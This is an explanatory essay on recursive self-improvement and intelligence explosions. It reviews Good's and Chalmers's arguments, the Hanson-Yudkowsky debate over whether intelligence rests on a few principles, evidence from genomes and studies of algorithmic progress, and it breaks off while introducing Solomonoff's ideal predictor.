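# Recursive self-improvement of AI, and whether a theory of intelligence would make it fast

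## What recursive self-improvement means, and why it might be fast

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, with each gain helping to produce the next. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines, once they had started, would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, traces the specific mechanism to a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. For decades afterwards, the idea was discussed mostly by futurists, a few philosophers and science fiction writers. Now, according to Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more and more of the work of designing and building its successor.

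An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up as it goes, so that AI capability far exceeds the human level within a short time. Recursive self-improvement need not lead to one. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term whether humans still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains soon taper off or keep accelerating. This breadth is useful because it leaves the speed of the process as a question to investigate rather than one settled by definition.

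### Good's argument

Good had worked with Turing on early computer designs and was among the first advocates of the Bayesian approach to statistics. The version of his argument that people still quote comes from a 1965 article, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where it takes up three sentences. In full, with a step that he left implicit, it runs like this:

1. Suppose there is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good called it "ultraintelligent".
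2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is better at designing machines than any person is.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine is in the same position with respect to its own successor, and so on up.

Good thought that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often cut that proviso from the quotation. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth).

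The argument depends mostly on step 4, which has gaps. J. S. Hall points out that even if humans can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind can build another equal to itself, it doesn't follow that either can improve without limit. Good assumed a machine better than humans rather than equal to them, which helps, but a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design a better machine. Good also compared the machine with the cleverest individual, but whole research communities develop AI systems, and beating one clever person at machine design is much easier than beating a whole community.

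The argument also doesn't imply that improvement would be fast. Steps 1 to 5 would hold even if every new machine took a century to build, so speed needs a separate argument. David Chalmers (2010) separates the two ideas in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's reasoning. What he calls the "speed explosion" goes back to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and human-level AI systems take over the work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers says physical limits would stop this well short of infinity, though perhaps only after speed had gone far past the human range.

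An explosion in either speed or intelligence could happen without any gain in the other. The halving series requires the entire design cycle to shrink when the designer thinks faster. Faster thinking would surely shorten some of the cycle, but it wouldn't make the concrete for a new chip factory set any sooner.

### One generation and its stages

A generation is one full pass from an existing AI system to a finished successor that can take over the design work, and the generation time is how long that pass takes on the calendar. Each generation has four stages. First, people or machines propose a change, such as a new architecture, a new training method, or better data. Second, they test it in experiments, usually on a small scale, and discard the many ideas that don't help. Third, they train the successor, which for present systems means a long computation that adjusts the billions of numbers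 inside a neural network. Fourth, they check whether the successor is more capable and whether to give it the next round of work.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to show how much generation time matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long studied the risks of advanced AI. The reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, meaning that each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round. The reaction took two minutes to double because about 0.6 percent of those neutrons came out late, from the slow breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain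 per round would have been the same, but the shorter wait between rounds would have made the reaction about 1,200 times faster.

Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, and the example should be used only for its one point. Ord uses the mathematics of growth to make a similar point, that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

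"Self-improvement" can describe two different processes. In the older picture, a program reads its own source code, rewrites it and runs the new version. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for something like this in 1998. In the picture AI companies now have in mind, a system helps to build a different system, which then replaces it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that the distinction blurs, since a program that rewrites itself often enough keeps little of its original code. The distinction still affects how long each improvement takes, because a program that edits its own code may be able to skip most of the training stage. A neural network's abilities depend on numbers set during training. Nobody can simply rewrite those numbers to order, so a new network generally requires a new training run. *Recursive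 Self-Improvement*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, accordingly lists neural networks among the designs that would find it harder to improve themselves.

Yampolskiy also distinguishes recursive self-improvement from self-modification and from simpler kinds of self-improvement. Some computer viruses modify their own code to avoid detection, without getting better at anything. Other programs improve by tuning their own settings, but their method of improving stays the same, and the gains soon stop. One of his examples is a program that optimizes other programs for speed. When it works on its own source code, it might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. To count as recursive, the process must also improve the system's ability to improve itself. By this standard, inventing a faster kind of memory counts, but buying more memory does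 not.

The opposite mistake is to infer recursion from rapid progress. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky himself noted that programs for the board game Go had just improved impressively fast without anything he would call seed AI. He had come to treat recursive self-improvement as only one input into the wider question of how a thinking system's power grows with more resources and optimization.

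### What counts as fast

From here on, "fast" means that AI goes from about human level to far beyond it in days to a few years. "Gradual" means that this takes many years and produces useful intermediate systems. Other writers define the categories differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a fast transition (minutes to days) from a moderate one (months to years) and a slow one (decades to centuries), so some transitions he called moderate count as fast here.

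In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that uses economic growth instead of a measure of intelligence. He counts the transition as slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. "Slow" is an odd word for this, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, while an economy growing at 3 percent needs more than twenty years to double. The test is about whether weaker AI systems visibly transform the economy before much stronger ones arrive.

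Growth can therefore be fast without being abrupt, as in one of Yudkowsky's three scenarios. He uses the reactor's multiplication factor as a metaphor for the return on investing intelligence in more intelligence. If the factor is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further improvement takes exponentially more work and the process stalls. If it is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work and the whole economy's growth rate climbs. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the economy might come to double every month to every year. That growth would be extremely fast but continuous, and no single system would race ahead. If the factor is well above one, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which one system improves its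 own software, or gets hold of much more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build new factories.

Yudkowsky takes an intelligence explosion seriously partly because human brains have stayed much the same throughout human progress. People used agriculture, science and computers to make further advances, but they could never use them to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. This is a good reason to think that progress could be faster than it has been in the past. It tells us less about how much faster, because that depends on how hard each further step turns out to be.

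### Chalmers and the extendible method

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, and that if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. It follows that there will be AI++. All of this holds "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest, or a deliberate effort to prevent it. His definitions assume that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) suggest a measure that does not depend on human traits, which is how effectively a system achieves its aims across many domains, divided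 by the resources it uses.

Chalmers's time words are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still expect the gradual outcome.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on an *extendible method*, a method of producing AI that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. If people first build AI by an extendible method, then by definition they can soon improve the method to produce AI+. It remains open whether the first method will be extendible, since not every way of creating intelligence is. Human reproduction, for example, creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at sex would not make babies more intelligent.

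Brain emulation may have the same problem. An emulation simulates a brain, neuron by neuron, closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. A team could succeed by copying the brain accurately, without understanding why the arrangement of neurons produces thought. Past a certain point, improving the method only makes the copy more accurate, not cleverer than the person copied. Chalmers allows that emulations could still help indirectly. They could run on faster hardware or in large groups, researchers could experiment with altering them, and we might learn how thinking works by studying them. But then AI+ would come from altering and studying the emulations rather than from more accurate copying.

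The copyists lack a theory of intelligence, a compact set of principles from which a designer could work out how to build a more capable system or predict how a proposed design will perform. Fermi had this kind of theory for his reactor. He calculated in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody had a comparable grasp of the algorithms of thought. A designer who did could identify which features limit an existing AI system and calculate the effect of changing them. This method is extendible almost by construction, since the designer would apply the same principles to each new design.

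Good, too, expected understanding to come first. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that we must understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design such a machine. Good offered his own "subassembly" theory, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of brain cells work together as units. He declined to guess what principles would be used in later machines, which other machines would design.

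A theory is only one way to get an extendible method. Chalmers thinks that machine learning and artificial evolution would probably be extendible too, because people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the evolutionary process. Neither requires anyone to know why the result is intelligent. So if a theory is especially important, it must be because of how quickly it would let designers extend the method.

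For the last step, from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and lists ways it might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation makes possible only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, the total improvement would be about 21 percent, too small for an intelligence explosion. However, the thesis only has to hold for some type of system that we can build, and for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

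Chalmers adds "soon after" to this step on the separate assumption that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains. His argument for speed again depends on fast thinking, which shortens the first stage of a generation (proposing changes) much more reliably than it shortens a training run.

### Sufficient, or necessary?

Two claims about theories of intelligence are easily confused. The sufficiency claim is that if designers had such a theory, they would build each generation of AI quickly. The necessity claim is that self-improvement cannot be recursive at all without a unified theory. Either claim could be true without the other.

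The necessity claim appears in *One-Magisterium Bayes* (tristanm, 2017), a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. tristanm defends the view that a single set of principles underlies all correct reasoning, namely Bayesian probability, the rules for revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in. The rival view, which tristanm calls "tool-boxism", is that there are only many separate methods, and people choose among them by experience and intuition. tristanm argues that if tool-boxism is right, we are led to think that recursive self-improvement is impossible, because a gain in one type of intelligence need not bring a gain in another. tristanm rejects tool-boxism and complains that critics of the intelligence explosion rely on it to reach this conclusion.

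The consequence does not follow, for a reason Chalmers had already given. Recursion needs only one capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are better at making systems with more still, and this capacity need not be general intelligence. His example is programming ability. Even if intelligence is a box of tools, it is enough that one of them is good for making better tools. Part of tristanm's point still holds, because other abilities would improve only as far as they depend on the self-amplifying one. A system might become a superb programmer and remain a mediocre judge of character, and Chalmers grants that the dependence cannot be taken for granted.

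In the post, tristanm also argues that a system that modifies itself must have some theory of intelligence to know which changes are likely to be improvements. But a designer can find out by trying a change and measuring the result. Evolution produced human intelligence without theory or foresight, though it took a very long time, so its example doesn't show that improvement without a theory would be fast.

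Large gains may not require recursion. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement*, another essay from the same community, lists around 30 kinds of improvement, from faster hardware to running many copies, and suggests that gains at different levels could multiply. If each kind doubled a system's power once, and all the doublings multiplied, the system would become about a billion (2^30) times more powerful. This calculation is very generous, since a faster processor, for example, achieves little if the system is waiting for data, but it doesn't depend on understanding intelligence.

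The sufficiency claim is harder to find worked out in detail. tristanm comes close, writing that if there is a theory of reasoning, a machine could presumably understand it and use it to update itself, but does not say how long an update would take. A commenter under the post, cousin_it, thought it likely that simple principles of correct reasoning exist, and that they "might lead to intelligence explosion". Getting from such principles to quick generations requires at least five premises. If each had an independent four-in-five chance of being true, the whole claim would have only about a one-in-three chance.

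1. A compact theory exists. Intelligence might instead be a large collection of separate parts, as Hanson has argued, with no description much shorter than the parts list.
2. Someone can find it. A theory could exist and still be beyond human researchers and the first human-level AI systems, or turn up only after decades of the slow experiments it was supposed to replace.
3. It yields working designs with little experiment. Engineers have had the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century, and they still use wind tunnels.
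4. Returns do not run out. A perfect theory might show, among other things, that the remaining improvements are small or very expensive.
5. No other stage is slow. Suppose a generation takes twelve months, nine for proposing and testing changes and three for training and checking the successor. A theory that reduced the nine months to nothing would make each generation four times as fast, and the next one would still take three months.

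## Whether intelligence rests on a few principles or on many separate parts

A theory of intelligence can speed up self-improvement only if intelligence has principles compact enough to write down. Yudkowsky thinks it does. Hanson, the economist, mostly thinks it doesn't. They argued about this on a shared blog in 2008 and in front of an audience in 2011, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the exchanges in a book. ("Foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion in a single system.)

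Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that programming it directly would take a few big insights and many small ones. They disagreed about the chance that one such program would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, which Hanson put below 1 percent and Yudkowsky above 10 percent. That outcome requires much more than a compact theory of intelligence, since the leading project would also have to outrun all its rivals. So someone could agree with Yudkowsky that intelligence rests on a few principles and still accept Hanson's estimate.

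In 2011 Hanson suggested that the dispute is about whether a mind's architecture or its content matters more. Architecture is the overall structure that lets a mind learn and grow, and content is everything it has accumulated, such as facts, routines and strategies. If architecture matters most, a few discoveries could transform a machine's abilities, but if content does, the machine has to acquire an enormous amount of it, and a clever design won't help much.

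### Yudkowsky's few insights

In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. Newton's calculus is one of his examples. Evolution rarely works this way, because it finds improvements close to what already exists. To illustrate, he imagines creatures that evolve arithmetic one case at a time. They first evolve the ability to add five to things, and later to add six to odd numbers. Eventually the special cases cover nearly every sum they encounter, and evolving general addition would no longer help them. An anatomist who examined their brains would find separate adding devices and might well conclude that addition has no simple principle. So even if our own brains are full of special-purpose parts, there could still be a simple way to do the same job.

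Yudkowsky's main evidence for such principles is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Their lines split about five million years ago, which he thinks is too recent for evolution to have built complex new machinery in the human brain. The two species have almost the same brain areas, though some are larger in humans, and humans may have one kind of neuron that chimpanzees lack or have very few of. Yet only humans do science. He concludes that a modest change to a mind's architecture can be worth more than millions of years of accumulated skill.

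In 2011 he guessed that about ten insights were still missing, each the size of Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning. He reached that number by comparing what cognitive scientists understood with what they didn't. He ruled out both one and a thousand, but admitted that the estimate was intuitive.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how a single missing insight could cause a jump in an AI's abilities. Suppose an AI needs several components, and researchers have built all but one. Until they find the last one, they keep improving the others, which does little for the system's overall performance. Once they add the missing component, the system might go directly from below human level to far above it. This could happen only if the other components were already very good but of little use without the missing one.

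Hanson explains the chimpanzee gap differently. He thinks humans gained culture, the ability to pass on what they had learned and add to it. Language made culture precise and portable, and free hands gave people more use for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough to support it, and chimpanzees couldn't copy humans well enough to catch up. He adds that chimpanzees do badly in human society partly because nobody has domesticated them. Most animals refuse to take orders, even when they are clever enough to understand them.

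Yudkowsky answered with the example of Kanzi, an ape who picked up some of the human skills that researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi grew up among people but did not become a scientist. But as Hanson pointed out, many people couldn't become scientists either, and we don't usually suppose that they lack a special piece of brain architecture.

Hanson's explanation still requires a small change in the brain to have had enormous consequences, since something had to make culture possible. But it casts doubt on whether there is another small change with effects that large left to find. When he asked Yudkowsky for one, Yudkowsky first suggested speed. A laptop runs at around two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires at most a couple of hundred times a second. Speed is a real advantage for machines, but it isn't evidence about whether thinking has simple principles.

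Yudkowsky's own account of human evolution also raises a problem for the idea that intelligence rests on a few principles. In 2008 he credited our lead over chimpanzees to "a whole bag of design improvements". In his account, modelling other minds led to modelling one's own, which supported language, which led to politics and made it more useful to outwit people, "or something". Such a set of improvements can be small by evolutionary standards and still not reduce to a few principles.

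### Hanson's thousands of modules

Hanson's best-known attack on the idea of a theory of intelligence is a satire, "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 post that *Our Future* reprints with others of his. Billions of people struggle each year to make a few things slightly better, and he suggests that they may just lack the grand unified theory of betterness. Whoever found it could use it to become healthier, richer and better organized, and to improve the theory itself. With the improved theory they could win over investors or voters, or build a better army. They might soon rule the world, so, he argues, it would be very important for the discoverer to be nice.

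Hanson thinks people who worry about an intelligence explosion are telling this same story about the word "intelligence". He argues that when we call a person, a company or a nation intelligent, we mean that it has many useful mental abilities. Making it more intelligent therefore requires improving many abilities, and there is usually no quick way to do that. He allows an exception when something, such as a drug, holds back many abilities at once, because removing it improves them all.

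Hanson had made a similar joke about cities the year before. By the figures he cites, the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of who else was there. The city's layout dates from the time of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works. Anyone who could make another fifty-mile square equally attractive would earn trillions. Yet we don't expect a mathematician to outcompete New York by discovering a theory of cities, because a good city depends on getting many details right, as Hanson thinks a mind does too.

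The argument behind the jokes is clearest in "I Still Don't Get Foom", his 2014 response to Bostrom's book, also in *Our Future*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them.
2. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, meaning separate pieces of mental machinery.
3. Inventing better software is itself a wide range of tasks, so a good inventor needs thousands of good modules too.
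4. To become a much better inventor, the system needs much better versions of that many modules.
5. This is far more invention than one project could manage, even a project as large as those that built the first nuclear weapons.

Hanson says of intelligence that "there's no one place to improve it". He compares a project that invents superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who forges an "industry" and waves it about in the town square. He also says that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice among reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

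Step 5 is the least relevant here because it is about a single project. A worldwide industry could improve thousands of modules, and might do so quickly if AI systems did the work. But if steps 1 to 4 are right, the industry still couldn't work out how to make those improvements from a compact theory.

*Irreducible Detail*, which Hanson wrote soon afterwards, gives a more general reason to doubt that such a theory exists. He argues that in several fields our best theories imply that no simple theory will ever predict the details. In finance, a cheap method of forecasting the price of a particular share would be so profitable that few people can possibly have it. In cryptography, no general trick seems to break all codes, and codebreakers have to know many specific things about codes and their weaknesses. He says much the same of thermodynamics, ecosystems, innovation and intelligence. A general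 theory can explain what intelligence is, but he thinks being smart mostly means having many tools, none of them fully general.

Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for using computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argues that if a few key insights were enough, this team should have pulled ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. He doubts that seeing modern software would have saved it, because a working tool also needs thousands of small insights from the people who build and use it. Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling, because a mouse doesn't change its user's brain.

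Modules can explain some of the evidence for a common core. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that something general lies underneath. But suppose the brain has 100 modules that vary independently from person to person, and each task draws equally on a random 50 of them. Any two tasks will then share about 25 modules, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though nothing in the brain corresponds to general intelligence.

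The betterness comparison is the weakest part of Hanson's case. A better joke and a better army have nothing in common except that somebody prefers them, so a theory of betterness would have no mechanism to describe. Learning, however, is a process. A system that finds patterns in whatever data it receives can work on faces, chess positions or French verbs, and a change that lets it learn from half as much data could help with all three. The idea of a powerful general learner is therefore less silly than a theory of betterness, though this doesn't prove that such a learner is possible.

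The city comparison has a similar problem. A good enough learner can acquire its own content, whereas an empty city with a perfect street plan still has to attract residents from elsewhere. Hanson replies that learning depends on content too. He cites the AI researcher Doug Lenat, who concluded from his program Eurisko that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Lenat tried to supply that knowledge in his next project, Cyc. As of 2011, Cyc had a great deal of content, but Hanson admitted that it still didn't learn fast.

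### What brains and genomes can tell us

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reached the same conclusion as Hanson by considering the brain. In the 1970s and 1980s he developed the view that a mind is a large society of simple, very different processes, which he called agents. He wrote that our intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not … any single, perfect principle". He later pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which have clearly different functions.

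Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, isn't convinced by Minsky's argument. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he notes that comets, planets and tides look like separate phenomena, but Newton explained them all with one force. The periodic table did something similar for chemistry. These examples support the opposite conclusion from Hanson's list, and it's hard to see how either list could settle whether intelligence is more like gravity or more like finance.

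Nielsen therefore tries to measure how complicated the brain's design is. Counting its connections gives a frightening answer. There are about 100 trillion of them, and describing each with just ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits. But nobody inherits a wiring diagram. The genome has to fit the instructions for growing a brain into much less space, so he estimates how much of it separates us from chimpanzees:

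- Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, out of roughly 3 billion.
- Each base pair is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to specify. That makes 250 million bits.
- Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half, which leaves 125 million bits.

English text carries about one bit per letter, so this much information is equivalent to around 25 million words, or thirty King James Bibles. It is about one half-billionth of the information in the wiring diagram. Nielsen thinks no single person could understand it all, but a large group of specialists perhaps could.

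Nielsen's figure for the genetic difference now looks too low. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo et al., 2025) covers stretches of DNA that earlier projects could not read, and reports that at least an eighth of one ape's genome does not line up one-for-one with another's. An eighth of 3 billion base pairs is 375 million, which at Nielsen's two bits per base pair gives 750 million bits, three times his figure. The true increase is probably smaller, because much of the mismatch is in repetitive DNA, where two bits per base pair is far too high. Even 750 million bits, or about ninety Bibles, is tiny next to 70 quadrillion bits.

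The more serious problem is that the estimate leaves out everything humans and chimpanzees share, and a chimpanzee's brain is already remarkable. Yudkowsky avoids this omission by starting with the whole genome, about 750 megabytes. He discards at least nine-tenths of it as junk and concludes that the brain's design is less complicated than Windows Vista. But an operating system has many separate parts, so a design could be less complicated than Vista and still not follow from a few deep principles.

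We can't infer from either figure how the information is organized. 125 million bits divided among 10,000 modules would give each one 12,500 bits, so the estimate is compatible with almost everything Hanson believes. A short description may also be very hard to find, or to understand once found. Nielsen himself doubts that anyone will write an intelligent program in under a thousand lines. He favours looking for simple ideas largely because he thinks optimists get more research done.

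An experiment published in *Nature* in 2000 gave more direct evidence that different parts of the brain learn in similar ways. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted the nerves of newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. In a normal visual cortex, small columns of neurons each respond to lines at a particular angle, and together they form an orderly map. As the ferrets grew, a similar map developed in the auditory cortex. It was messier than usual but unmistakable, and in simple tests the animals seemed able to see with their auditory cortex.

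So at least some of the difference between "visual" and "auditory" cortex comes from the input the tissue receives. However, as Nielsen notes, the tests covered only very crude vision, and ferrets can't report what they see. The experiment also involved only two sensory areas in young animals. A common method of organizing sights and sounds might be one principle of intelligence, but we still wouldn't know how many more there are for planning, language or reasoning.

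### One training method, many abilities

AI researchers have spent decades testing whether it is better to build in many specific abilities or one general way of learning. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, summarized the results in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by writing human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but in each field, general methods that could use more computing power eventually did much better.

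Large language models have since taken this much further. Developers train a model to predict the next piece of text, then train it further with examples and feedback. These models can translate, write software, prove theorems and answer legal questions, though nobody wrote a separate module for translation or law. They are the best evidence we have against Hanson's 2014 view that a project could become much better at learning only by becoming better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

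He was right about other things, though. In 2011 he said that machines were far behind us and would somehow have to inherit what is in our heads, and that AI usually succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. Language models did inherit an enormous amount of human knowledge, and they did need cheap hardware. (Hanson expected the knowledge to come mainly from scanned brains. It was Yudkowsky who imagined an AI reading the internet.)

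This breadth also did not depend on the deep understanding that Yudkowsky thought designers would need. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the field's progress partly to a tight loop between testing and development. Researchers train systems directly on measures of success, so performance can keep rising without a mature scientific theory of why it rises. So a general learning method exists, but people found it without first having a theory of intelligence.

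In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the method used in the main stage of training language models improved through a few large changes or many small ones. They began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made this training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A method is ten times more efficient by this measure if it reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute (the amount of calculation).

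The researchers first replaced newer components of a small modern model with older ones to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Their effects partly overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, while the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

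The large gains came from two other changes. One was replacing the LSTM, the design most language models used until 2017, with the transformer. The LSTM reads text in order and carries a running memory, while the transformer relates each word directly to the others. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other change was a corrected rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Researchers derived the rule from a scaling law, a measured formula for how error falls as models grow.

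Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the changes the team examined give a combined gain of 3,360 times. The move to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the corrected rule for 3.7, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. Because these gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, which gives the two big changes 88 percent.

This result seems to favor a few big ideas, but it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), thousands of times fewer than leading models had by 2023. The total also falls well short of 22,000, though other researchers think 22,000 may be about ten times too high. The team left out improvements in data because the estimates were too uncertain. The transformer combines several ideas, so counting it as one change is partly a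 choice about how to count.

Progress in algorithms usually looks gradual, which fits Hanson's picture of many small contributions. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace, who found that algorithms for chess, Go and several other problems tended to improve in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that compute for notable AI models has grown about fourfold each year. If an idea becomes more valuable as compute grows, one invention plus steadily rising compute can produce the same smooth curve as a steady stream of inventions.

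### A simple rule and complicated knowledge

Much of the dispute goes away if we separate the rule by which a system learns from what it ends up knowing. The basic rule for training a neural network fits on one line:

*new w = old w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)*

Here *w* is one of the network's parameters. The slope measures how much the error would rise if *w* increased slightly, so the rule moves *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the error, with η setting the size of the step. The computer applies this rule to every parameter, then repeats the process with new data, perhaps a million times. A student can program a basic version in an afternoon, although the code that runs it efficiently across thousands of chips is far longer.

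Training produces billions of numbers that encode grammar, chemistry, chess openings and much else. Nobody can derive this knowledge from the training rule alone, because most of it came from the data. The trained network may well contain thousands of specialized parts of the kind Hanson describes. Sutton himself says that the contents of a mind are hopelessly complicated, and he concludes that we should build in only the methods for discovering those contents.

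Hanson seems mostly right about what an intelligent system knows, and Yudkowsky has the better case about how it can learn. A compact theory of the learning rule is at least conceivable. Mathematicians have defined an ideal learner, AIXI, in a single equation. But no computer can run AIXI, and Shane Legg has proved that any highly powerful predictor that a computer can run must be complex. A compact theory of the knowledge is much less likely, for Hanson's reasons. Even with a perfect theory of learning, an AI's successor would have to learn chemistry or get it from its predecessor.

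### Whether a crude version comes first

Paul Christiano argues in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that if there is a key idea still to find, it probably won't arrive all at once. Because many people are looking for anything that makes AI more useful, someone will probably find a version of the idea that works rather badly before anyone finds one that works superbly. People will start using the worse version, so the superb one will be a modest improvement on what they already have.

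He applies this to chimpanzees as well. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science or invent technology, so it isn't surprising that they are bad at both, or that a fairly small change made humans much better. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so an AI just short of the human level should already be valuable, unlike an ape just short of that level.

The transformer fits his account quite well. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network give more weight to the words that matter most. Translation researchers began adding attention to older designs in 2014, and it was useful there three years before anyone built a network around it.

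The reply is that a crude version may be almost useless. Yudkowsky told an audience in 2011 that dialing 90 percent of his phone number correctly doesn't reach 90 percent of him. Fermi's reactor was similar, since the reaction would have died away in an almost identical pile with one fewer layer. Even Hanson accepts that a brain emulation would do nothing useful until it was right, and would then do everything the person could do. If computers are cheap by then, whoever builds the first working emulation can run a great many copies.

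The question is therefore whether the remaining ideas in AI have thresholds of this kind, and whether anyone finds them early. The transformer had no sharp threshold, but its value depended on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if better algorithms help mainly at large scales, even a large improvement in their quality won't bring arbitrarily large advances until developers have the compute to use it.

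Conversely, when people discover an idea late, the compute it needs may already be available. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from the LSTM to the transformer multiplied compute efficiency by about 77 at the compute of 2017 and by about 352 at the compute of 2023 (for slightly different versions of the transformer). If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, the whole 352-fold gain could have come within one generation of models. Christiano's argument implies that this was unlikely, because with so many people looking, somebody would have found a worse version years earlier.

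## Mathematical theories of ideal intelligence, and why they do not yield working designs

Some theories of intelligence can be stated in a few lines. If a designer could turn one of them into a working program, that would strongly support Yudkowsky's side of his argument with Hanson. The best known of these theories come from IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute where Marcus Hutter, Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber all worked in the early 2000s. Hutter and Legg started from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, two decades before his article on the speed explosion.

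### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Solomonoff wanted a method for predicting the next symbol in any sequence of 0s and 1s. That covers a lot, since text, pictures and temperature readings can all take this form. He treated every computer program that prints a sequence as a possible explanation of the data. His method goes roughly like this:

1. Take all the programs that could run on some fixed general-purpose computer.
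2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. One extra bit halves the weight.
3. Drop every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next symbol, in proportion to their weights.

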